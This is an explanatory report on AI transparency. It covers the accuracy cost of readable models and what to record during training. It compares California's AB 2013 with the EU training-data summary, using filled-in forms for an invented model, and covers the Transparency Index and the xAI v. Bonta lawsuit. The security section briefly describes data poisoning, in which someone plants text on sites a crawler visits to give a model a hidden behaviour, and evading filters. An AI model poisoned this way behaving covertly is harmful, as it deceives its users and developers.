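Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. The models are old, so the 20-point gap is a poor guide to how much performance is lost today. Legibility in this sense also differs from explainability, because a reader can check a clear solution without learning how the model found it.

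Kim and Lee largely avoided losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained one Llama 2 7B model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so that a small checker could verify them. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3% right, though Kim and Lee suspect this was partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions clearer. The rewriting model had to preserve the solver's answer but not the reasons for it, so its text may be an after-the-fact justification.

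Milder requirements reduce performance less. Training a model to reason can make it switch languages partway through its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for using only one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, scores with this reward were similar in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

Readable reasoning also takes more tokens. Bakker and Anwar trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another model rated from 0 to 4 how complete and understandable the reasoning was, and the average on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Bakker and Anwar then applied their method of rewarding informative reasoning, described earlier, which recovered 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

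On competition mathematics, the method recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings, so the trade-off depends on the task. The team reports accuracy for two sets of questions, including competition mathematics, and the method did not reduce it on either. In this experiment, more readable reasoning therefore mainly meant longer and more expensive answers.

### Who would pay for a readable model

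If a readable design needs 22% more computing power, as in the example, a run the size of Steerling-8B's would cost about $70,000 more, and a $1 billion run would cost $220 million more. With a fixed number of chips, a developer would need about 110 days for the run instead of 90, and a rival could release its own model in that time. The developer could instead accept the higher loss and sell a slightly weaker product. It would also pay for any extra computation each time the finished model ran.

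The most likely buyers of a readable language model are organisations that have to justify their decisions, such as lenders, insurers, hospitals and public authorities. But many of their decisions rely on tables of data, and Rudin's work suggests that for such data a simple scoring model would often be as accurate as a complex one. A scoring model would also be much cheaper than any language model. A readable language model is more useful when the evidence is text, such as medical notes or letters of complaint. Even then, buyers would have to accept lower accuracy than that of the leading models, and the explanations they got would be incomplete.

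There is little public evidence of what such buyers would pay. Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs*, reports that the company raised $9 million in a seed round led by Initialized Capital. The investors evidently think a market could develop, but this doesn't show that customers would pay more for a readable model.

No leading developer is known to have built its main model with a concept layer or sparse weights. Written reasoning is easier for these companies to offer, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows customers only summaries of it, and some of Anthropic's models leave it out by default. A developer that is alone in adopting a readable design accepts a performance loss that its rivals avoid. If a regulator or a very large customer required such a design from every supplier, the loss would remain, but the competitive disadvantage would mostly disappear.

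## Recording how a model was trained and publishing the record

A developer can publish a useful account of an ordinary transformer, without needing a special architecture, if its team kept notes during training. For models released before August 2, 2025, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) allows developers to leave out information that is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, but they must state and justify each gap.

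### What to record while training runs

Web pages change and disappear, so an address without a collection date does not identify the text the model learned from. Terms of use change too. A forum that allowed reuse in 2023 may forbid it in 2026, and a developer that recorded only the forum's name cannot show which terms applied when it copied the posts.

For each filter, the team has to save the code, the settings and the number of documents before and after. Schlag (2026), in a presentation on Apertus, reports that honouring opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the data in other languages. Nobody could work out these percentages from the finished dataset, because the removed pages are no longer in it. The team should also record why it made each choice. If a log shows only that somebody relaxed a toxicity filter in March, a later engineer can't tell whether the aim was to stop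 the filter from wrongly flagging a dialect or just to get more text.

For synthetic data, the record should include the prompts and the name and version of the model that wrote the text. Companies withdraw old models, and after that nobody can rerun the prompts or test the original model for biases it may have passed on.

Preference judgements are hard to interpret without the raters' instructions. Suppose a developer tells raters in April to prefer the more complete answer and in May to prefer the more cautious one. If nobody recorded which instructions applied to which judgements, the raters seem to contradict each other, and the reward model learns a mix of the two instructions.

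Developers can partly reconstruct the computing power they used. An ordinary transformer needs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the adjustments:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. The formula leaves out failed runs, small trials and the work of filtering the data, so the team has to log those. The total also affects which rules apply. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model, and the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

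### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet records why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. It is mainly for people deciding whether to train a model on the data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), modelling it on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components.

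A model card is a short document describing a finished model's intended uses, limits and test results, including separate results for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. It is mainly for people deciding whether to use the model. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish have a similar purpose but are much longer.

The two formats complement each other. A model card might show that a model answers poorly in Tamil, while the datasheet shows that Tamil makes up 0.01% of the training text, which suggests that adding more Tamil text would help. Both began as voluntary practices, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of the model-sharing site Hugging Face that found only 44.2% of models had a model card.

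### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of each system's training data online. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to the public in California. Developers must post a new summary before each substantial modification, including fine-tuning. The law counts testing and validation as training, so it covers test datasets too. It exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or, if available only to federal bodies, for defence. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, although the AI company xAI has sued to overturn it.

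To show what the law requires, the next table fills in its twelve items for Heron, an invented text model with 8 billion parameters from an invented company with 600 employees. Heron's training text came from these sources:

| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 3,600 billion |
| The company's own crawler, HeronBot | 1,200 billion |
| Synthetic text | 700 billion |
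| A public collection of program code | 300 billion |
| A licensed news archive | 100 billion |
| Patents | 60 billion |
| Wikipedia | 40 billion |
| Total | 6,000 billion |

| Item in AB 2013 | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public, licensed and proprietary data | The seven sources above, with versions and owners |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It makes our models more helpful | Code for programming help, news for questions about recent events |
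| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | 6.0 trillion tokens in 7.1 billion documents |
| 4. Types of data points | Text | 80% web pages, 12% synthetic exercises, 5% code, 3% other, plus 400,000 rated pairs of answers |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection | May include protected material | Yes, including the news archive and most web pages. We know the licence of 9% of documents |
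| 6. Bought or licensed data | Some data comes from partners | We licensed the news archive until 2028 and bought nothing |
| 7. Personal information | May be present incidentally | Yes. We removed email addresses and phone numbers, but 0.4% of 10,000 sampled pages still had one |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information (figures about groups of consumers) | May be present | Yes, in published market surveys. None comes from our customers |
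| 9. Cleaning and its purpose | We filter for quality and safety | To reduce abusive output, a toxicity filter removed 2% of English pages, but 5% of those in African American English |
| 10. Collection period | Various periods | Common Crawl: 2024. HeronBot: March 2025 to February 2026, now finished |
| 11. Dates of first use | During development | Pretraining data: March 3, 2026. Ratings: June 1, 2026 |
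| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, 700 billion tokens of worked exercises, because the web has too few in German |

Real entries can be as vague as the invented ones. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also gives the quantity as "trillions of tokens". For the second item, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says that its datasets further the company's mission to unite emotional and raw intelligence. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies specific datasets.

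These entries may still be legal. AB 2013 doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary has to be, it allows ranges instead of exact numbers, and a plain "yes" is enough for the last item. It sets no penalty of its own, but *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) discusses possible enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

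### The European template

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight and fully open ones, to publish a training data summary on a form from the European Commission. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. For models released before August 2, 2025, the deadline is August 2, 2027. A company that becomes the provider of somebody else's model by modifying it has to report only the data it added.

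The table shows the form's main fields, again completed for Heron. It mentions robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may copy from a website.

| Section of the template | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Developer, model and release date | Heron, 2026 | Heron-8B version 1.0, not based on another model, in the EU since September 1, 2026, with contact details |
| 1.3 Size | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | The same box, plus "6.0 trillion tokens" |
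| 1.3 Languages | Multilingual, with strong English | English 61%, German 9%, French 8%, the other 21 official EU languages 12%, all others 10% |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | Every Common Crawl snapshot from 2024 and version 2 of the code collection, with links, plus patents and Wikipedia |
| 2.2 Private datasets from others | Yes, text | Yes, a news archive of 100 billion tokens. No other private data |
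| 2.3 Crawled data | News, blogs and educational sites | HeronBot, March 2025 to February 2026, did not enter paywalled pages. A file lists 200,000 domain names |
| 2.4 User data | See our privacy policy | No data from any of our products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Various models | The name and version of the model that wrote the exercises, with a link to its own summary |
| 2.6 Other data | Vendors create data for us | 900 raters in four countries compared 400,000 pairs of answers. We attach their instructions |
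| 3.1 Opt-outs | We respect opt-outs | We applied each site's robots.txt of February 1, 2026 to HeronBot's pages and Common Crawl, which removed 6% of the text |
| 3.2 Illegal content | We may use automated filters | We removed 41,000 pages that a classifier flagged as terrorist content and a person confirmed |

Some of the useful entries go beyond what the Commission requires. For size, the developer only has to tick one of three ranges, and the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. For licensed data, the developer need only confirm that it used some and give the type of content, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

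A developer must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Heron's public text totals 4 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 120 billion tokens. The company has to name Common Crawl and the code collection but can describe the patents and Wikipedia in general terms.

For websites that it crawled itself, the company must list the 10% of domains that supplied the most content. If HeronBot copied text from 2 million domains, the company would have to list 200,000 of them. A small or medium-sized company would have to list only 1,000, because its requirement is 5% of the domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that companies answer publishers who ask about domains that aren't on the list.

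The domain list leaves out Common Crawl because it counts as a public dataset, so the list misses three quarters of Heron's web text. A publisher can search Common Crawl's public index for its own pages, but it first has to know which snapshots the developer used.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. It names Common Crawl without specifying a snapshot. The form requires domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The question about licensing agreements has boxes for "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third, "other", and ticked that. The only crawler the summary names is GPTBot, yet the collection period starts in March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The summary does not explain who gathered the earliest pages.

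Other developers leave similar gaps. By early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Even the Swiss National AI Institute's summary (2026) for Apertus 1.5, a fully open model, declares the use of crawlers without giving details, according to the lab's *Apertus v1.5*. Blankvoort and colleagues, who work with the lab, have broken the form down into 242 checks that a developer could go through before publishing.

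### How the two forms compare

| Detail | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of data points, or a range | One of three ranges for each type of content |
| Datasets | Sources or owners | Names of large public datasets, general descriptions of most others |
| Websites | Not specified | Top domains from the developer's own crawling |
| Intellectual property | Whether the data includes protected material | How the developer handles opt-outs |
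| Personal information | Whether the data includes any | Whether the developer used data from its products |
| Filters | What the developer changed and why | Measures against illegal content |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market |
| Updates | Before each substantial modification | Every six months if the developer adds relevant data, or sooner after a major change |

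The European form is more useful to a publisher, who can look for its domain name or block a crawler named in the form. California's form is better on data cleaning because developers must state the purpose of each change to the data. Neither form requires developers to disclose the exact mixture of sources, the effect of each filter, the raters' instructions or the computing power used. The AI Act requires developers to report computing power in separate technical documentation, which authorities can request but the public can't see. A developer could therefore complete both public forms correctly without revealing enough for an outsider to measure representation bias.

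### Degrees of openness

A developer can also release parts of the model and its data.

| Degree | What outsiders get | What they can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | Answers to prompts | Run bias tests and paired prompts | Examine activations, or keep using a model that the company withdraws |
| Open weights | Parameters | Edit activations, fine-tune the model and run it indefinitely | Count who appears in the training data |
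| Fully open | Parameters, data and training code | Search the data, test the filters and repeat parts of the training | Read off why the model gave an answer |

Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, has a stricter standard for AI. It requires developers to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though they don't have to release the data itself. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included this data recipe. Complete releases do exist, and in the report's introduction Mozilla praises a Swiss national model for releasing its weights, data and training code.

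The Apertus team publishes its training scripts, data pipelines, evaluation code and checkpoints, along with a 119-page technical report that Schlag describes as a guide to training a language model from scratch. Outsiders can use the pipelines to test the team's decisions. For example, a researcher could run the toxicity filter on posts in a Swiss German dialect and count how many it would delete. People who also have the training data can search it for their own writing, or check whether it contains benchmark questions, which can inflate the model's score.

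The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, also publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo models, including OLMo 3 from November 2025. Its tool OLMoTrace links a model's answer to the training text within seconds, in three steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, because a phrase such as "on the other hand" would match a huge number of documents.
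3. It retrieves documents that contain these stretches and ranks them by how relevant they are to the conversation.

Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a treaty, and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence on a web page that appears three times in the training data. The user has a likely source for the mistake, and the developer can remove the page before training the next version. But as with Steerling-8B's search for similar passages, a match does not prove that the page caused the answer.

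To test whether a page in the training data caused a model's behavior, a researcher has to train the model again without that page. This can take much less computation if a fully open release includes the order of the data, because the researcher can restart from the last checkpoint before the page was first used instead of from the beginning.

Publishing a full training dataset makes it harder for people to withdraw their data later. A developer can honor a new opt-out in its next model, but it can't delete the copies of the dataset that others have already downloaded.

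### What different readers need

Most people will never open a dataset. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build products with it, and 56 people who work on AI policy.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice meets their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
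| Want sources for the answer to a low-stakes question | 72% | 48% | 55% |

All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, but policymakers rated information about training data higher than the other groups did. Users wanted to check the answer they were given, and their needs changed with the situation. Only 12% of users put a statement of what the system should not be used for among their top three features in a low-stakes example, compared with 44% in an example about health.

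The survey measured what people thought was available, not what developers had published. Of the 400 participants, 112 could not say whether information about training data was available. The team also recruited policymakers mainly through personal contacts, so that group may not be typical. Still, even specialists struggle to find these documents. The AI Accountability Lab discovered some summaries only by accident, and found OpenAI's on a general help page, separate from the model documentation.

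One document is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. Heron's users would benefit most from a warning in the product about medical questions, while a newspaper would want a searchable list of domains. A company that fine-tunes Heron would need the datasheet, and a researcher studying bias would need the data.

### Access for outside assessors

Readers of a published record can rarely check whether it is true. Some companies now let selected outsiders see unpublished internal information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

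OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

This kind of access avoids the main commercial objection to publication, because an assessor can read a confidential list of datasets without passing it on to rivals. If the agreed scope allowed it, an assessor could also compare a company's training data summary with its internal logs, which people who see only the summary cannot do.

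But giving a few assessors access does not replace publication. A newspaper can find out whether a model was trained on its articles only if an assessor looks for them and is allowed to report the result. METR concentrates on catastrophic risks, so it has little reason to check how much Tamil a dataset contains. The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot choose them or turn them away.

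## Why developers disclose little about training

The Apertus and K2 teams publish nearly everything about how they trained their models. Most large companies publish far less than they could, and the best available measure suggests they became more secretive in 2025.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are large models that can serve many purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), released in December, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question about the company's main model, and the company gets a point for publishing a good enough answer.

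Of the 100 questions, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. One question covers the five largest sources of licensed data, for example, and another covers the mix of languages. Most of the points are for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company would earn the same point for publishing low pay rates for its data workers as for publishing high ones.

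| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original | Original | Revised |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points, about half its 2024 total, and Mistral's fell 37, more than two thirds. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on.

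### Whether companies really became more secretive

Changes in method explain part of the rise in scores in 2024 and part of the fall in 2025. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from companies responding to these requests.

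The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, required more useful answers, and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Without the four newcomers, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 list also dropped out, which further affects the comparison.

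Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Mistral did not submit one, but neither did Anthropic, whose score fell by only five points, and Meta did. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change in scoring can explain.

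The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. In a narrower review, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It found uneven progress and warned that developers increasingly share information privately instead of publishing it.

### Copyright

The most obvious reason for secrecy is the risk of copyright lawsuits. As Wan and colleagues note, Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Authors had accused the company of downloading pirated copies of their books. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's liability therefore depended largely on where it got the books, which a list of sources would reveal.

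US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer with 100,000 books registered in time in its data could owe $75 million to $15 billion if it lost in court.

The law is also unsettled. One California judge held that Meta could train on copyrighted books without consent. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked for permission to appeal, citing rulings that went the other way. An appeals court ruled against a legal research startup in a dispute over content from the database Westlaw. The court said the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately. A developer that publishes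 a detailed list of its training data today cannot know whether a later ruling will make that list evidence of infringement.

Secrecy protects developers less once someone sues, because plaintiffs can demand information about the training data. But they still depend on what the company hands over. In another case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

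Secrecy mainly protects a developer from people who don't know that they have a claim against it. This protection is a strong commercial motive for secrecy but a weak public justification, since one purpose of disclosure is to help these people find out. The motive is weaker for developers that choose their sources carefully.

### Trade secrets and help to rivals

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has made the fullest public case for treating training data as a trade secret. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes its legal complaint. The company argues that finding data its competitors lack is a key to success, and that a dataset loses much of its value once competitors know about it. It says that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. xAI says it makes employees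 sign confidentiality terms and gives them access only to the datasets they need.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets but doubts that a high-level summary would reveal them. A company with a new filtering method can say that it filters its data without describing the method. California also doesn't require developers to disclose how they divide their data between pretraining and post-training.

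The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports California's law, gives a different reply in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people. This reply is less convincing, because a company's selection of sources can be valuable and secret even if each source is public.

Information too general to count as a trade secret may still help rivals. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's argument that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This is plausible for an exclusive licence or an unusual archive, but not for Common Crawl or Wikipedia, which most developers already use. A developer could also wait a year before naming its less obvious sources, when the names would help rivals less, although users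 would then have to choose a new model without that information.

Among companies that release their models' weights, legal risk seems to explain secrecy about training data better than fear of helping rivals does. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download the models that the Index assessed, yet all three ranked in the bottom half. If they were mainly worried about helping rivals, they probably would not have released the weights, although the data could still help a rival build its next model.

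### Security and the cost of documentation

Publishing details of the training data can help attackers. Someone who knows which small websites a crawler visits could plant text there to give the model a hidden behaviour, which is called data poisoning. Someone who knows a filter's exact settings can write text that gets past it. If a developer removed papers because they could help someone make a weapon, publishing the list would show anyone trying to make one which papers to read.

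Outsiders need some of the information that developers withhold on security grounds to check for security risks. Hattingh points out that knowing the data's sources helps them assess the risk of poisoning. CAIDP adds that removing certain data may be the best protection against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that without disclosure nobody outside a company can tell whether it has removed that data. Security is a good reason to show the most sensitive details only to regulators or assessors, but it hardly justifies hiding whether the data includes patents or news.

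Documentation also takes staff time. If five people spent a year on it at $300,000 each, the total of $1.5 million would be 0.15% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, but nearly five times the estimated cost of pretraining Steerling-8B. California's law adds to the work because it covers releases since 2022, for which a developer may have to reconstruct information it never recorded.

Cost is therefore a good reason for small developers to disclose little, but a weak one for large developers. The Index results also weaken the cost explanation, since Writer and AI21 Labs scored much higher than Google despite being far smaller. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve their disclosures. This suggests that much of the difference in scores comes from how hard a company tries.

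### Whether disclosure harms a company

IBM is a partial test of whether disclosure drives customers away, because it disclosed enough to earn points on six indicators where no other company did. IBM and Writer both raised their scores substantially in 2025, which they probably would not have done if earlier disclosures had driven away many customers.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. On questions about data, labour and computing power, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine. Business customers' lawyers may want to know where the data came from before their clients sign a contract, while few people ask this before using a chatbot. But selling to businesses does not guarantee openness. Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, had a middling total and earned no points for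 basic information about its model.

IBM also has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Anthropic. It earns most of its money from other software and services, and its Granite models don't compete with the strongest chatbots. Its experience shows that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell models to businesses, but a leading developer might lose an advantage by doing the same.

The leading companies may see little to gain from disclosing more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and scored in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no incentive to earn a high one. A law could change this by requiring the same disclosures from every competitor, but companies have begun to challenge such laws in court.

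### What xAI claims

On December 29, 2025, three days before California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It published a limited disclosure the next day. The company, which has since become SpaceXAI, makes three constitutional claims:

- The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. xAI argues that forced publication destroys its trade secrets and therefore takes its property.
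- The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI argues that the law compels speech, and that its exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others.
- The Fourteenth Amendment requires laws to give fair notice of what they demand. xAI says it cannot tell whether it may name "the Internet" as a source or must list particular websites.

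The company also questions whether the information would help anyone. Its complaint gives the example of a model that provides driving directions. Most customers could not judge whether training on 10,000 road maps is better than training on 1,000, but they can see whether the directions work. This argument is fair for the number of data points but weaker for other items, since a doctor might reasonably want to know whether a model's medical data ends in 2022.

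### Why the judge refused to block the law

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI did win one preliminary point. California had argued that the company had no right to sue yet, but the judge found a credible risk of enforcement because the state would not rule it out.

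Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had acknowledged that many developers use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could try to fix this later by describing specific secrets to the court in confidence.

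Even then, xAI would have to show that the law takes its trade secrets. One version of its claim treats forced disclosure as an outright seizure of property, and Hattingh knows of no company that has won such a case over trade secrets. Under the other version, which has succeeded before, the court would weigh the economic damage, the law's public purpose and what the company could reasonably have expected when it invested. The law applies back to 2022, which helps xAI here because a company cannot now decide to keep an old model out of California.

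The free speech claim came closest to succeeding. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome of such cases can depend on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | Laws rarely survive |
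| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Laws can survive |
| *Zauderer* review | It requires only factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive |

A law that makes companies publish information directly normally faces strict scrutiny in California's federal courts, unless it concerns commercial speech. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it helps people compare products they might use. He then chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has mostly reserved the *Zauderer* test for misleading advertising. The result was provisional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order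 at length, including Bernal's view that there was a "distinct possibility" xAI would eventually win on this claim, for example by proving that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

He was less receptive to xAI's argument that the statute was vague. The statute lists what a summary must include, and xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

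### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July 2026 the state told the court that AB 2013 requires "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Several groups filed briefs in its support. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued for a relaxed test and said that the law does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

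The judges heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case. A ruling for California would settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, not whether the law is constitutional.

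Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad ruling for xAI, applying strict scrutiny, could endanger laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover leading developers' safety practices. A lawyer who helped organise a brief against xAI expects the courts to favour California. But even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a better chance of delaying new laws than the *Zauderer* test would.

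In a related case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. This roughly fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's view that plain facts about a product are easier to require than judgements about contested matters. They advise legislators to ask for the sources of training data and warn that a duty to assess possible bias would be harder to defend. Disclosure laws may therefore do little to promote fairness, because a list of sources reveals little about bias.

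### What the laws have produced

The first disclosures under AB 2013 were vague, as the OpenAI and Inflection AI entries quoted earlier show. Popular AI reports that xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups of data. In its AB 2013 statement, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, but its European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives 2013 as the start date. The two dates may refer to different things, such as when OpenAI copied pages and when those pages appeared, but readers can't tell.

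California's Justice Department requested money to monitor and enforce the law's disclosure requirement. But if officials demanded much more detail than a "high-level summary" suggests, they would strengthen xAI's argument that the law goes too far. That gives the state a reason to be cautious while the appeal is pending, and developers a reason to wait before disclosing more.

The European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first requests for information that month. A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer, though a request does not mean the company has been found to have broken the law. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far less than Anthropic paid to settle a single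 copyright case. A developer with similar legal risks might therefore publish a vague summary of its training data and risk a fine, because a precise summary could lead to a lawsuit.

### Why a list of data may not be enough

Stricter enforcement would make developers publish longer lists of what their datasets contain, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that this would not make them accountable, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest the decision to include it. Teams build datasets through many improvised choices, but the documents they publish afterwards describe a tidy sequence of steps, so readers never learn that the team could have chosen differently.

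Orr's main example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find and prioritise pages. Orr cites research showing that these methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A newer site in Tamil with few incoming links might never enter the data, and a list of sources would not show that a rule had excluded it.

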